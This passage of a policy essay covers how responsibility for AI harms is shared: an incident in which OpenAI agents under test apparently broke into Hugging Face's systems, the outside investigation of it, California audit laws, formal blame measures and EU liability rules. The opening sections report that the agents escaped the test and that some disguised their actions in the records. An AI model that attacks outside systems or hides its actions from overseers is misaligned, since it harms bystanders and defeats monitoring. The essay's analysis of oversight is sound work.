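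OpenAI owed outsiders more than ExploitGym did, because it controlled the agents and the computers they ran on. It had a good reason to remove safeguards that would have stopped the models from attempting the tasks, but less reason to do without close monitoring. OpenAI reports that the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe. It could presumably have used them to monitor the agents without blocking them, since blocking would have spoiled the test.

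Unlike patients in a drug trial, Hugging Face could not refuse to take part. Since a developer can't ask everyone on the internet for permission, it should keep dangerous tests well away from other people's systems. It should also decide in advance what will stop a test, so that staff on call at night don't have to weigh a colleague's experiment against a stranger's safety. Pausing for a few days would have harmed OpenAI far less than the break-in harmed everyone involved. If agents escape anyway, the developer should quickly warn the people affected and help repair the damage.

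OpenAI arguably also owes Hugging Face compensation even if it took reasonable care, much as the owners of the *Reynolds* had to pay for the damage to the dock. OpenAI chose to run a risky test and benefited from the results, while Hugging Face bore part of the cost. The comparison is imperfect because the ship's crew knew they were damaging the dock.

Developers should still test models for dangerous abilities, because otherwise they might discover those abilities only after releasing the model. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's help with the investigation and argued that no single company working in secret would solve AI safety.

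### Access, payment and independence

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood to investigate, but it also set the terms. It chose the dates and agreed on seven questions, most of them about what the agents had done and why. The investigators did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its plans to prevent another attack. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and couldn't run the main model involved. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, although they stated that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it.

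A commenter on the forum copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* accused OpenAI of imposing very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash. The criticism is fair if the aim is to decide who was at fault, since the investigators mostly could not examine OpenAI's decisions, but it is less damaging to the findings about the agents. OpenAI twice invited the investigators back to fill gaps in their data, and eventually gave them about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning, though many of these lacked a small part of the activity.

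Even full access can leave an evaluator with a false record. In about 7% of the records, agents had disguised some of their actions, though only in small experiments as far as the investigators could tell. The three investigators also had far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents that they described as often unreliable. An evaluator in this position should keep its own copies of the evidence and check a sample by hand.

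METR took no payment for the investigation, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, a benefit it valued at roughly $400,000. The investigators used the models to analyse the records and run experiments, so this was hardly a gift in the ordinary sense. They were more concerned about METR's dependence on good relations with AI companies, and they knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. They wrote that this had affected some of their judgement calls during drafting and editing, though they stood by their conclusions.

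Few evaluators are so candid about this pressure, and refusing a fee isn't enough to remove it, because an evaluator that needs the developer's permission to come back still has a reason to be tactful. A legal right of access would help with this. Money from a common fund would help reduce the dependence on fees, rather like the proposed board that would have assigned credit-rating agencies to banks.

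Anthropic suggested much of this in June 2026, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). Its proposal would require developers of advanced AI by law to engage independent evaluators and show them unredacted risk reports and the developers' most capable models. Evaluators would have to protect confidential information but could otherwise publish their concerns, including about how the developer had treated them. Government or pooled funding would keep them financially independent. Anthropic has an obvious interest in the rules for its own industry, but these rules would give it less control over its evaluators.

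### Whether approval should protect a developer in court

The first version of California's bill SB 813 would have given developers a large incentive to accept outside checks. It would have let private organisations certify AI products and protected the developers of certified products from lawsuits. The state removed that protection in stages before Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill in September 2026.

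| Version of SB 813 | Effect of approval on a lawsuit | If the pharmacy's assistant had approval |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | A complete defence against claims for injury or property damage, except for intentional misconduct | The customer would lose, even if both the developer and the chain had been careless |
| May 2025 | The court presumes that the developer took reasonable care, unless evidence shows otherwise | She could still win against the developer if she found evidence of carelessness, and the chain would have no special protection |
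| September 2026, now law | An audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case | The court could weigh the audit along with everything else |

Supporters of the original bill argued that AI changes too fast for ordinary regulators, and that independent experts could keep safety standards up to date. The Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* praised the bill for managing risks through voluntary cooperation instead of heavy regulation. Legal protection would also have given developers a reason to invite testers in. Without it, a cautious company lawyer might advise against an audit, because the findings could help somebody sue.

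The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) explains why the bill's first version went too far. Suppose a company buys certified software for self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. If one of them killed a pedestrian, the family could not have recovered anything from the company or the software's developer. The company would also have had a reason not to look for problems, since it would have lost its legal protection only for intentional misconduct. Certifiers competing for customers might have lowered their standards, and the worst penalty for a bad certifier was losing its status. The bill's sponsor, the organisation Fathom, hoped to become one of the certifiers.

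The Consumer Attorneys of California, a lawyers' group, added that courts could already take good standards into account. A developer that had met them could cite this as evidence of care, so it didn't need immunity as well.

The objections to complete protection are convincing, because it would have turned an evaluator's limited finding into a ruling on harms the evaluator had never considered. A presumption of reasonable care is easier to defend, but it could still be a serious obstacle for an injured customer, because the developer holds most of the evidence about how it built and tested its model. The presumption would be fairer if it covered only the version and the dangers the evaluator had tested, and only when the developer had disclosed everything it knew. On those terms, a test of single medicines would give the filter firm no protection against a claim about combined doses.

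GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the law as signed, which is voluntary. It takes effect in January 2027, and a state agency has until January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations". These organisations may charge the companies they assess a market rate, but the fee can't depend on the result, so a company can't pay extra for a favourable report. An evaluator may still worry that it will lose the next contract if its report is critical.

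A companion law, described in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), sets up a public register of AI auditors by 2029 and lets people report misconduct. Auditors may not seek or accept a job with a company while auditing it. An earlier version would have extended the ban for 12 months after the audit, which would have better protected against auditors going easy on a future employer.

Other proposals would make audits compulsory. In 2026 the Illinois legislature passed a bill, SB 315, that requires the largest AI developers to hire outside auditors every year, and a draft federal bill would require audits by a licensed verifier twice a year. If developers have to accept audits, lawmakers have much less reason to offer them protection from lawsuits in return.

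## Ways to calculate each contributor's share

An audit may help a court decide which of the pharmacy's suppliers were careless. If several were, someone still has to decide how much responsibility each should bear. Philosophers, computer scientists and economists have proposed methods, some for dividing responsibility after a harm and others for dividing the work of preventing one.

### What a good division should achieve

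A division of responsibility should be fair, complete and effective. It is fair if nobody gets blame or burdens they don't deserve. It is complete if it leaves no gaps, such as the "responsibility voids" that Braham and van Hees describe. It is effective if it makes harm less likely.

These aims can conflict. Suppose the pharmacy chain holds its pharmacists responsible for every wrong dose, although each has five hundred answers an hour to check. Someone is then responsible for every error, but the arrangement is unfair to the pharmacists. If the chain instead blamed people only for mistakes they had a real chance to prevent, nobody would be responsible for some of the injuries. The most effective policy might be to charge the model developer for every wrong dose, since only the developer can retrain the model. That would be unfair if the developer had told its customers not to use the model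 for medical advice.

4TU, a federation of Dutch technical universities, describes the problem of many hands as a tension between two of these aims, completeness and fairness. Effectiveness can suffer too. *The duality of shared responsibility*, a paper on international law, argues that sharing responsibility can make it harder to tell who is responsible for what and open new gaps.

Which aim should come first probably depends on what people are dividing. Blaming an innocent person wrongs them even if it makes everyone else more careful, so fairness matters most for blame. Completeness matters more for tasks. The chain can pay a pharmacist extra for an unfairly heavy workload, but if nobody has the job of adding up doses, customers will get hurt.

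### Settling the division by a fair procedure

People who work together often disagree about what makes someone responsible. One engineer may think she is responsible only for the tasks in her contract, while another thinks anyone who can prevent a harm should do so. In *A procedural approach to distributing responsibilities in R&D networks*, Doorn (2010) proposes that they need only agree on a fair procedure for handing out the tasks, even if they never settle this disagreement.

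The proposal uses two ideas from the political philosopher John Rawls. In "wide reflective equilibrium", a person compares their judgements about particular cases, their moral principles and their broader theories, and adjusts all three until they fit together. An "overlapping consensus" is an arrangement that people with different moral views can each accept for their own reasons. It differs from a bargain, which people may accept only because the other side is stronger.

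Doorn takes two norms for the procedure from Ibo van de Poel and Sjoerd Zwart. The first is that everyone with a reasonable stake should take part or be represented, and should feel free to raise unwelcome arguments. The second is that participants should learn from one another, at least enough to see that other views of responsibility are legitimate.

Doorn tried this with a project that used sensors to monitor people with chronic lung disease at home. Twelve small and medium-sized companies took part, along with several universities and research institutes. Interviews with 13 of their representatives produced a list of eight moral issues, such as how secure the system should be and who could see the patients' data. Eight participants then met in a room with computers that let them discuss and vote anonymously. They assigned each issue to a part of the project, discussed their reasons and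 assigned the issues again.

In the first round, the participants spread the tasks widely. In the second, they gave more of them to the project's managers and to the partners who worked with patients. Some participants at first thought that most of the issues fell outside the project, but by the end they had placed most of them within it. Soon afterwards, the team met to discuss what its trials with patients would require.

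Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects to this approach because people with different moral theories may disagree about what "fair" means, so their views may not overlap. The workshop partly answers this objection. Doorn gave the participants a questionnaire about their moral outlook, and the results didn't predict how they assigned the tasks. People with different outlooks sometimes agreed. Five of the eight argued at least partly from fair workloads, an idea that most moral theories can accommodate.

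But eight people are a small sample, and they were already working on the same project. They also interpreted the result differently. Some saw a joint duty, while others saw a job for the managers or the clinical partners. Doorn acknowledges that a workshop with another structure might have worked just as well, and that having an ethicist at project meetings probably made the researchers more attentive to moral issues. Patients had little involvement in the project, so the norm of including everyone was only partly met.

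The pharmacy chain could hold a similar meeting with its suppliers, its pharmacists and a patients' group before launching the assistant. Meeting then would help because no firm would yet know whose mistake would cause the first injury, and so which rule would suit it. The hardest part would be getting a large model developer to attend, since it can offer the chain a standard contract and refuse to discuss it.

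### Deciding who contributed

A procedure for assigning tasks doesn't help much once someone is in hospital and nobody assigned the tasks beforehand. People then need to work out who contributed to the harm. The NESS test, which counts something as a cause if it is a necessary element of a sufficient set, can be stated exactly. Let *E* be the harm and *c* something that actually happened. Then *c* is a cause of *E* if there is a set *S* of things that actually happened for which all three of these hold:

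- *c* ∈ *S* (*c* belongs to the set)
- *S* ⇒ *E* (the whole set is enough to produce the harm)
- *S* ∖ {*c*} ⇏ *E* (the set without *c* is not enough)

Braham and van Hees illustrate the test with three walkers who lift a fallen tree off a trapped jogger, although two could have lifted it. None of the three was necessary, because the other two could have managed. But any two of them form a sufficient set, and neither of the two could have lifted the tree alone, so each of the three walkers is a cause of the rescue.

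Being a cause isn't enough for responsibility. Braham and van Hees add that the person must have had a reasonable alternative that made them less likely to contribute. They measure this by an option's "avoidance potential", written ρ. To find it, one lists the combinations of actions that the other people might rationally choose, and counts those in which the option would not be a cause of the harm. Someone who chose option *s* is responsible if *s* was a cause and there was a reasonable option *s*′ with

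ρ(*s*′) > ρ(*s*)

In the pharmacist's case, we assume for simplicity that a review catches every wrong dose. The model's answer may be right or wrong and the filter may be working or faulty, which gives four possible situations. Skipping the review contributes to harm only if the answer is wrong and the filter is faulty, so its avoidance potential is 3. Doing the review never contributes to harm, so its avoidance potential is 4. Because reviewing scores higher, the pharmacist is responsible for the injury if reviewing the answer was a reasonable option. With five hundred answers an hour it may not have been, and responsibility then depends on whether the manager who set the workload had a better option.

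Responsibility depends on whether people could have avoided contributing to a harm, even one they could not have prevented. Braham and van Hees imagine two snipers who shoot the same victim at the same moment. The first sniper knew that the second would shoot regardless, so holding fire wouldn't have saved the victim. The first sniper is still responsible, because he or she could have avoided being a cause of the death by holding fire. By contrast, a driver who gives up a car to an armed thief isn't responsible when the thief uses it in a bank robbery. Refusing would have had a higher avoidance potential, but nobody can reasonably demand that the driver risk being killed.

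This test gives a yes-or-no answer for each person. Braham and van Hees don't use it to calculate amounts, and they note that some philosophers doubt whether responsibility can be divided into shares.

### Measuring how much each party contributed

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, do calculate amounts. They begin with an election. If a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, each voter seems less responsible for the victory than if the result had been 6 to 5. Chockler and Halpern define a cause's degree of responsibility as

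1 / (*k* + 1)

where *k* is the smallest number of other things that would have had to be different for the outcome to depend on this cause. In the 6–5 election, one changed vote would have changed the winner, so *k* is 0 and each winning voter's degree is 1. In the 11–0 election, five other people would have had to switch sides before any one vote became decisive. That makes *k* equal to 5 and each voter's degree 1/6. Anything that wasn't a cause has a degree of 0.

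The definition matches ordinary judgements fairly well. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes experiments in which people judged how responsible each member of a group was after the group had played a triangle-counting game. Chockler and Halpern's measure predicted these judgements better than two simpler measures, including one based only on how far off each player's own count was. This is evidence about how people assign responsibility, though they may assign it badly.

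Degrees of responsibility don't have to add up to 1, so dividing a bill requires another method, such as the Shapley value. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation, but it works for losses too. The calculation adds the contributors' faults one at a time, in every possible order. In each order, the harm first occurs when one particular fault is added. A contributor's share is the fraction of orders in which that fault is theirs.

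In symbols, let *n* be the number of contributors, and let *v*(*S*) be 1 if the faults of the group *S* are enough to cause the harm and 0 if they aren't. The share of contributor *i* is

φ(*i*) = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

where the sum runs over every group *S* that doesn't include *i*, and |*S*| is the size of the group. Shapley proved that this is the only method that meets four conditions. The shares add up to the total, people who contribute equally get equal shares, and people who never make a difference get nothing. If someone combines two separate problems, each person's shares in them also add up.

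### Two versions of the pharmacy case

In the original story, the customer was injured because the model gave a wrong dose (M), the filter missed it (F) and the pharmacist skipped the review (P). Removing any one of these faults would have prevented the injury, so *k* is 0 and the degree of responsibility is 1 for each. The Shapley value is based on the six orders in which the faults can be added. The injury happens only when the third fault is added, and each fault is third in two of the orders, so each share is 2/6, or 1/3.

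Now suppose the model's answer contained two errors. It gave too high a dose of paracetamol, and it failed to warn the customer that the cold remedy was dangerous with her blood pressure tablets. The filter was supposed to catch the wrong dose and the pharmacist the missing warning, but neither did. Either error alone would have put her in hospital.

The model's answer still has a degree of 1, because a correct answer would have kept her safe. The filter's miss has a degree of 1/2. Even if the filter had worked, she would still have been injured because the warning was missing, so one other thing, the skipped review, would have had to change for the filter to make a difference. The skipped review has a degree of 1/2 for the same reason. The Shapley shares again come from the six orders.

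| Order in which the faults arrive | Fault that completes the harm |
|---|---|
| M, F, P | F |
| M, P, F | P |
| F, M, P | M |
| F, P, M | M |
| P, M, F | M |
| P, F, M | M |

The wrong answer completes the harm in four of the six orders, and each of the other two faults does so in one. The two versions therefore compare as follows.

| | Wrong answer (M) | Filter's miss (F) | Skipped review (P) |
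|---|---|---|---|
| One error: degree of responsibility | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One error: Shapley share | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Two errors: degree of responsibility | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Two errors: Shapley share | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

If the customer's treatment and lost wages came to £60,000, the Shapley value would assign £20,000 to each fault in the first version. In the second, it would assign £40,000 to the wrong answer and £10,000 to each of the other faults.

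These results seem reasonable for dividing a bill but rather odd as a measure of blame. The filter firm was equally careless in both versions, yet its share falls by half only because a pharmacist it had no contact with failed to catch a different error.

Engineers can also use the degree of responsibility before anything goes wrong. Chockler and Halpern suggest it as a measure of how well a system copes with failures. On a day when the model is right, the filter works and the pharmacist reviews every answer, each has a degree of 1/3 for the customer's safety, because she would still be safe if any two of them failed. If the filter can't detect a certain kind of error and the chain stops the reviews, the model's degree rises to 1, which means that a single failure will hurt someone.

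### Adding what people knew

Chockler and Halpern treat blame separately from responsibility, because a person may cause harm without any way of knowing it. They define the degree of blame as the degree of responsibility that someone should have expected to have, given their information before they acted:

degree of blame = Σ (degree of responsibility in a situation) × (probability of that situation)

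Their example is a firing squad of ten marksmen. One has a live bullet and the others have blanks, but none of them knows who has the bullet. After they all shoot, the marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the prisoner's death, and the others have 0. Each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

In the pharmacist's case, suppose that one answer in 1,000 is dangerous and the filter misses one dangerous answer in ten. A pharmacist who knows only this would expect a skipped review to matter in 1/1,000 × 1/10 of cases, or one in 10,000. But this customer asked about two remedies together. Suppose that one in 50 answers to such questions is dangerous and the filter misses half of the dangerous ones. The chance that a skipped review matters is then 1/50 × 1/2, or one in 100. If the pharmacist should have known those figures, the pharmacist's degree of blame is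 a hundred times greater.

The degree of blame depends heavily on which information one uses to calculate it. Chockler and Halpern discuss a doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing that it can kill people with high blood pressure. The degree of blame is 0 given what the doctor actually knew, but high given what the doctor would have known after reading the medical literature and checking the patient's blood pressure. Using what the doctor came to believe after the patient died would give a third figure. The second standard best fits the idea of culpable ignorance.

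The firing squad example also shows that this method can seem far too lenient. It would give each of the ten marksmen a tenth of the blame because nine of the rifles held blanks, but all ten intentionally took part in a killing. On Kutz's account of complicity, each would be accountable for it.

### What the numbers leave out

Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave people's intentions and alternatives out of their measure of responsibility. They mention President Truman, who was clearly partly responsible for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Whether dropping the bombs was wrong also depends on what else he could have done and what would have followed.

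These calculations also leave out duty. Braham and van Hees recall a puzzle in which someone promises to water a neighbour's plant but forgets, and the plant dies. The plant would also have lived if the Queen of England had watered it. By the NESS test, her failure to water it is as much a cause as the forgetful person's, but nobody blames her, because she never promised anything. People have to decide who had a duty before they calculate shares.

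Equal shares can also hide large differences in profit and power. In the first version of the pharmacy case, the pharmacist's fault counts as much as the developer's. But the developer earns money from every answer and can change the model, while the pharmacist earns a wage and may be unable to refuse the workload. This difference is a reason to hold the pharmacy chain responsible for the skipped review, and to ask separately whether the pharmacist did anything wrong.

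The result also depends on which faults are counted. Adding the customer's failure to read the packet to the first version makes four necessary faults and lowers each share from 1/3 to 1/4. The developer would then pay £15,000 instead of £20,000, although it behaved no better. Counting the chain's decision to cut reviews separately from the pharmacist's skipped review would make five faults of 1/5 each. The chain would pay for two of them, or £24,000.

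Splitting a fault can also help the party that committed it. In the second version, the model's two errors counted as one fault with a share of 2/3. If the developer persuades an investigator to treat them as separate faults, there are four faults in two matching pairs, and each fault gets 1/4. The developer's total would then drop to 1/2, saving it £10,000 even though the model's answer is the same.

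Braham and van Hees accept that no way of choosing what to include is morally neutral. A committee member who voted against a bad decision may seem innocent if investigators consider only the vote, but less so if they also consider that the committee could not have met without that member. Braham and van Hees think investigators can still justify their choice. For the pharmacy, a sensible rule would be to include only people who failed in a duty, and count faults separately only if different people could have prevented them. Under that rule, the customer would be left off the list unless she had ignored a clear warning.

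More contributors also mean more guesswork. With ten possible faults there are 1,024 combinations, and the Shapley value requires a judgement about whether each combination would have caused the harm. A computer can do the arithmetic, but perhaps nobody knows whether the filter would have caught a slightly different answer.

The Shapley value is most useful as a starting point for dividing compensation among parties who were all at fault. It is much less suitable for dividing blame, because the total amount of blame need not be fixed. If three people each knowingly let a dangerous answer through, each may deserve as much blame as if they had acted alone.

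### Giving the job to whoever can do it most cheaply

The party that contributed most to a past harm isn't always the best one to prevent the next. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should often place the cost of accidents on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party who can prevent them at the lowest cost. That party will then take precautions whenever they cost less than the accidents.

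Suppose that wrong advice about combined doses causes £100,000 of harm a year at the pharmacy chain. The developer could retrain its model for £900,000 a year, the filter firm could add a check on total doses for £40,000, and the chain could build its own check for £25,000. If the chain were the filter's only buyer, the chain would be the cheapest avoider. But if the filter firm sells to 20 similar chains, the firm should add the check, because it would protect all of them for £40,000, while 20 separate checks would cost £500,000. This is often a good argument for giving duties to toolmakers, because one repair can help all their customers.

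A precaution that takes each person little time can take a great deal in total. A customer can read the packet in about a minute, so she may look like the cheapest avoider. But if the assistant gives a million answers a month, a minute for each adds up to nearly 17,000 hours, and some customers would still misunderstand the packet.

Calabresi's rule also needs information that a court or regulator may lack. In a 1972 article, Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff therefore proposed asking who is in the best position to compare the costs of accidents with the costs of avoiding them, and to act on that comparison. In the pharmacy case, that is probably one of the firms, because the customer can't know how often the assistant is wrong.

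Even if the filter firm does the work because it is efficient, it need not pay for all of it. The chains could pay a little more for a better filter, or the developer could contribute. Sharing the cost may seem fairer, since the filter firm might have done nothing wrong and the developer's model may be the source of the errors. Blame for the earlier injury would remain a separate matter.

A more serious problem arises when safety depends on several firms. If the law makes one of them responsible, the others may do less.

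### How a weak rule can make products less safe

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) studies this difficulty with a mathematical model. The players are a regulator that sets minimum safety levels, a "generalist" that develops a general-purpose AI model, and a "specialist" that adapts it for a particular use. In the pharmacy case, the developer would be the generalist and the chain would be the specialist.

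The players move in this order:

1. The regulator announces a minimum safety level for the generalist, the specialist, both or neither.
2. The two firms agree how to split the revenue.
3. The generalist develops the technology to a safety level *a*.
4. The specialist raises it to a final level *b*, or leaves it where it is.
5. The firms share the revenue, which is higher for a safer product.

If either firm refuses to take part, both get nothing. Laufer and colleagues assume that each firm wants to maximise its own profit and can predict how the other will respond. They also assume that the cost of improving safety rises with the square of the improvement, so doubling the improvement quadruples the cost.

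In the simplest version, a product with safety *b* earns revenue of *b*. If the firms split it equally, their profits are

generalist: *b*/2 − *a*²

specialist: *b*/2 − (*b* − *a*)²

Without regulation, the specialist and the generalist each improve safety by 0.25, because any further improvement would cost them more than the extra revenue it brings. The product ends up with a safety level of 0.50, and each firm makes a profit of about 0.19.

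Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist to bring the product's safety to 0.49, slightly below its current level of 0.50. If the generalist invests nothing, the specialist must raise safety from 0 to 0.49 by itself. That costs it 0.240, and its half of the revenue is 0.245, so it still makes a tiny profit and stays in business. The generalist gets 0.245 without investing, which is more than it made before, so it stops investing and safety falls to 0.49.

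The formulas give the following results for four possible rules, with an equal split of revenue each time.

| Minimum safety level | Generalist's level (*a*) | Final level (*b*) | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.49 for the specialist only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 1 for the specialist only | 0.29 | 1 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.5 for the generalist and 1 for the specialist | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

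A drop of 0.01 is small, but a weaker rule can do more damage. With an equal split, setting a minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 for the specialist alone reduces safety to that minimum. The worst of these rules makes the product about a quarter less safe. If the minimum is below 0.375, the generalist earns more by ignoring the rule and investing as before. A strict rule for the specialist alone raises safety but leaves the specialist with no profit.

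Laufer and colleagues prove that such a harmful rule exists for any revenue split that gives each firm a share. They also ran nearly 50,000 simulations of a version of the model in which firms invest in performance as well as safety. In some of these simulations, weak rules aimed mainly at the specialist again reduced safety.

Rules for both firms can do better. With minimum levels of 0.5 for the generalist and 1 for the specialist, safety doubles and both firms earn more than they did without regulation. They can't easily reach these levels by themselves, because each would have to trust the other. If the generalist invested 0.5 first, the specialist could break its promise and add only 0.25, which would raise its own profit to about 0.31 and lower the generalist's to about 0.13. A rule that binds both firms removes this temptation, which may be one reason companies sometimes ask for regulation.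 An enforceable contract might do the same, if the firms could agree on how to measure safety.

The model simplifies the AI supply chain. It treats safety as a single number that the specialist can always raise by spending enough, but a pharmacy chain may be unable to repair a bad model at any price. It also assumes that revenue rises with safety, which requires buyers to be able to tell a safe product from a dangerous one. It leaves out separate toolmakers and doesn't count injured customers' losses in anyone's profit. Laufer and colleagues show that weak regulation can backfire, but they have no data on how real firms have responded to such rules, so they don't show how often this happens.

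Even so, a regulator can easily guard against the danger by checking how safe existing products are before it sets a minimum standard. If only pharmacies had to pass an easy test on single medicines, the model developer might stop testing for medical mistakes, since the pharmacies would have to deal with them anyway. If the regulator also required the developer to test its model on combined doses, the developer could not pass all of that work to the pharmacies.

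## How law and contracts divide liability

Safety standards apply before anyone gets hurt. If the pharmacy's customer ends up in hospital anyway, a court will use legal rules instead of a Shapley calculation to decide who has to pay.

### Fault, strict and joint liability

Under fault liability, which English-speaking lawyers usually call negligence, the customer must prove that a firm failed to take reasonable care and that this caused her injury. Under strict liability, if she proves that a product was defective and that the defect injured her, its maker must pay even if it took reasonable care.

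Several firms may be liable for the same injury. Under joint and several liability, the injured woman can collect the whole sum from any one of them, and that firm can then recover the others' shares. Suppose the pharmacy is in the EU, her losses come to €60,000, and the model developer, the filter firm and the chain each ought to bear €20,000. She can collect €60,000 from the chain, which can then claim €20,000 from each of the others. If the filter firm has gone bankrupt, the other two firms have to cover its share, whereas she would lose that €20,000 if each firm owed only its own share.

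A firm can owe money without deserving blame, as the owners of the *Reynolds* did. Employers generally have to pay for mistakes their staff make at work, so the chain would pay for a pharmacist's careless review even if its managers had done nothing wrong. Courts also judge carelessness by what a competent person would have done, so a trainee who tries hard may be liable for an error that few people would blame them for.

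A firm can also deserve blame but owe nothing. If the filter firm carelessly lets a hundred dangerous answers through, and every customer happens to check the packet, nobody has an injury to sue over.

Legal liability can reasonably differ from moral blame because blame should fit what someone did, while liability should also compensate injured people and give firms a reason to prevent injuries. Liability works best when the firm that pays could have made the product safer and someone can show the court what went wrong. The firm that could prevent the harm at the lowest cost, which Calabresi called the "cheapest cost avoider", may not be the one that holds the evidence.

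Firms can't avoid liability by blaming the computer. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a man that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal made the airline pay, rejecting its argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, as Blycha, Myint and colleagues note in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026). The ruling was sensible, because the airline knew its own refund policy and could correct the chatbot or switch it off.

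### When a deployer becomes the provider

The EU's AI Act is mostly meant to prevent injuries. It sets safety duties and lets authorities fine firms that neglect them, but an injured customer can't use it to claim compensation. Many of the duties fall on providers of "high-risk" systems, a category that covers AI for certain sensitive purposes, such as screening job applicants, and AI in certain regulated products, such as some medical devices. A website assistant that works out doses for individual patients might be high-risk if it counts as a medical device that needs an outside check, but one that only explains opening hours isn't.

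Article 25 determines who the provider is when a product passes through several hands. According to the official text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, a deployer, importer, distributor or anyone else becomes the provider by doing any of the following:

- putting its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market, although a contract may allocate the duties differently
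- substantially modifying a high-risk system that remains high-risk afterwards
- changing the purpose of another system, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk

If the pharmacy chain starts using its general-purpose assistant to rank job applicants, the chain becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even if it didn't change any code. The company that supplied the assistant is no longer the provider of that system.

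The original provider must still help the new one. Under an amendment from July 2026, it has to hand over technical documentation, explain known limitations and ways the system fails, and provide access for testing. It may protect its trade secrets. But it owes none of this help if it clearly said that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

Under this exception, a supplier can add one sentence to its terms, and a business that ignores it takes on the provider's duties without having the supplier's knowledge of the system or the evidence about it. That seems fair if the business saw the warning and could have chosen another product. It would work less well if every large supplier used the same sentence.

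The Act has no separate category for toolmakers, but Article 25 covers them as suppliers. The provider of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with anyone who supplies an AI model, tool, service, component or process for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. The filter firm might have to disclose how it labelled doubtful doses, how many dangerous answers each setting misses and when it changes the filter. The Act's introductory notes list testing and evaluation among suppliers' services, so makers of test suites probably need such agreements too.

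Such an agreement would supply much of the evidence that was missing in the pharmacy case. However, Article 25 doesn't settle what happens if the two sides disagree about what is necessary, and a small business may still get a standard contract. The EU's AI Office may publish free model contract terms, but nobody has to use them.

The duty to make an agreement doesn't apply to people who publish tools under a free and open-source licence, unless the tool is a general-purpose AI model. The researchers behind Marabou, the free proof tool, wouldn't need an agreement with a company that downloaded it. This is reasonable, because they earn nothing from their users and may not know who they are. The company can also inspect the code and decide not to use it. OpenAI's free filter models are a harder case, since a regulator might consider them general-purpose models.

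The July 2026 amendments also affect toolmakers through the definition of a "safety component", since an AI system that serves as one in a regulated product can be high-risk. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a component has a safety function if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. If the pharmacy's assistant were a medical device that needed an outside check, an AI filter meant to stop overdoses could be high-risk too. The filter firm would then have a provider's duties because its product was meant for safety, which is nearly the opposite of a neutrality defence.

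These rules for high-risk systems don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the same regulation postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed sensitive uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. If a system was lawfully on the market before the relevant date, firms can keep selling it without meeting the new requirements, as long as its design doesn't change significantly.

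### When software is a defective product

The revised Product Liability Directive will soon give injured customers in the EU a better claim. It covers products that firms first market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to *Liability for defective products*, a European Parliament summary of the law. Rules from 1985 still apply to older products. An assistant that the chain launched in November 2026 would fall under those rules, but a later update that changed it substantially could bring it under the new ones.

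The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software as a product, whether people install it or use it over the internet. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider its foreseeable uses, including use with other products. A firm can't make a defective product safe in law by listing everything that might go wrong, so a notice that "answers may contain errors" wouldn't protect the chain.

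Information by itself is not a product. In 2021 the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected a claim under the old rules against an Austrian newspaper. A column had told readers with joint pain to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, instead of minutes, and a reader had a toxic reaction. The assistant is more like a faulty calculator than a newspaper, because it works out an answer for each customer. The model developer might argue that a wrong dose is also just bad information, but that argument therefore seems weak.

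When a product's whole purpose is to prevent damage, the Directive requires courts to take into account any failure to do so. Its example is a smoke alarm. A filter that lets a dangerous dose through has failed in the same way. Claiming neutrality wouldn't help its maker, but a court might decide that nobody is entitled to expect a filter to catch everything.

Several parties in the pharmacy case could be liable.

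| Party | Position under the Directive | A possible defence |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy chain | Counts as a manufacturer if it put its own name on the assistant | The customer was partly at fault, for example by ignoring a clear warning |
| Filter firm | Liable if its component was defective and made the assistant defective | The fault came from the chain's design or instructions |
| Model developer | Liable on the same terms as the filter firm | Nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available |
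| Volunteer who gave away a free tool outside any business | Not liable, but the chain answers for the tool if it built it into the assistant | None needed |

The filter firm could use its defence if the chain had written a policy covering only single medicines, but not if the firm had installed its own lenient default without asking the chain.

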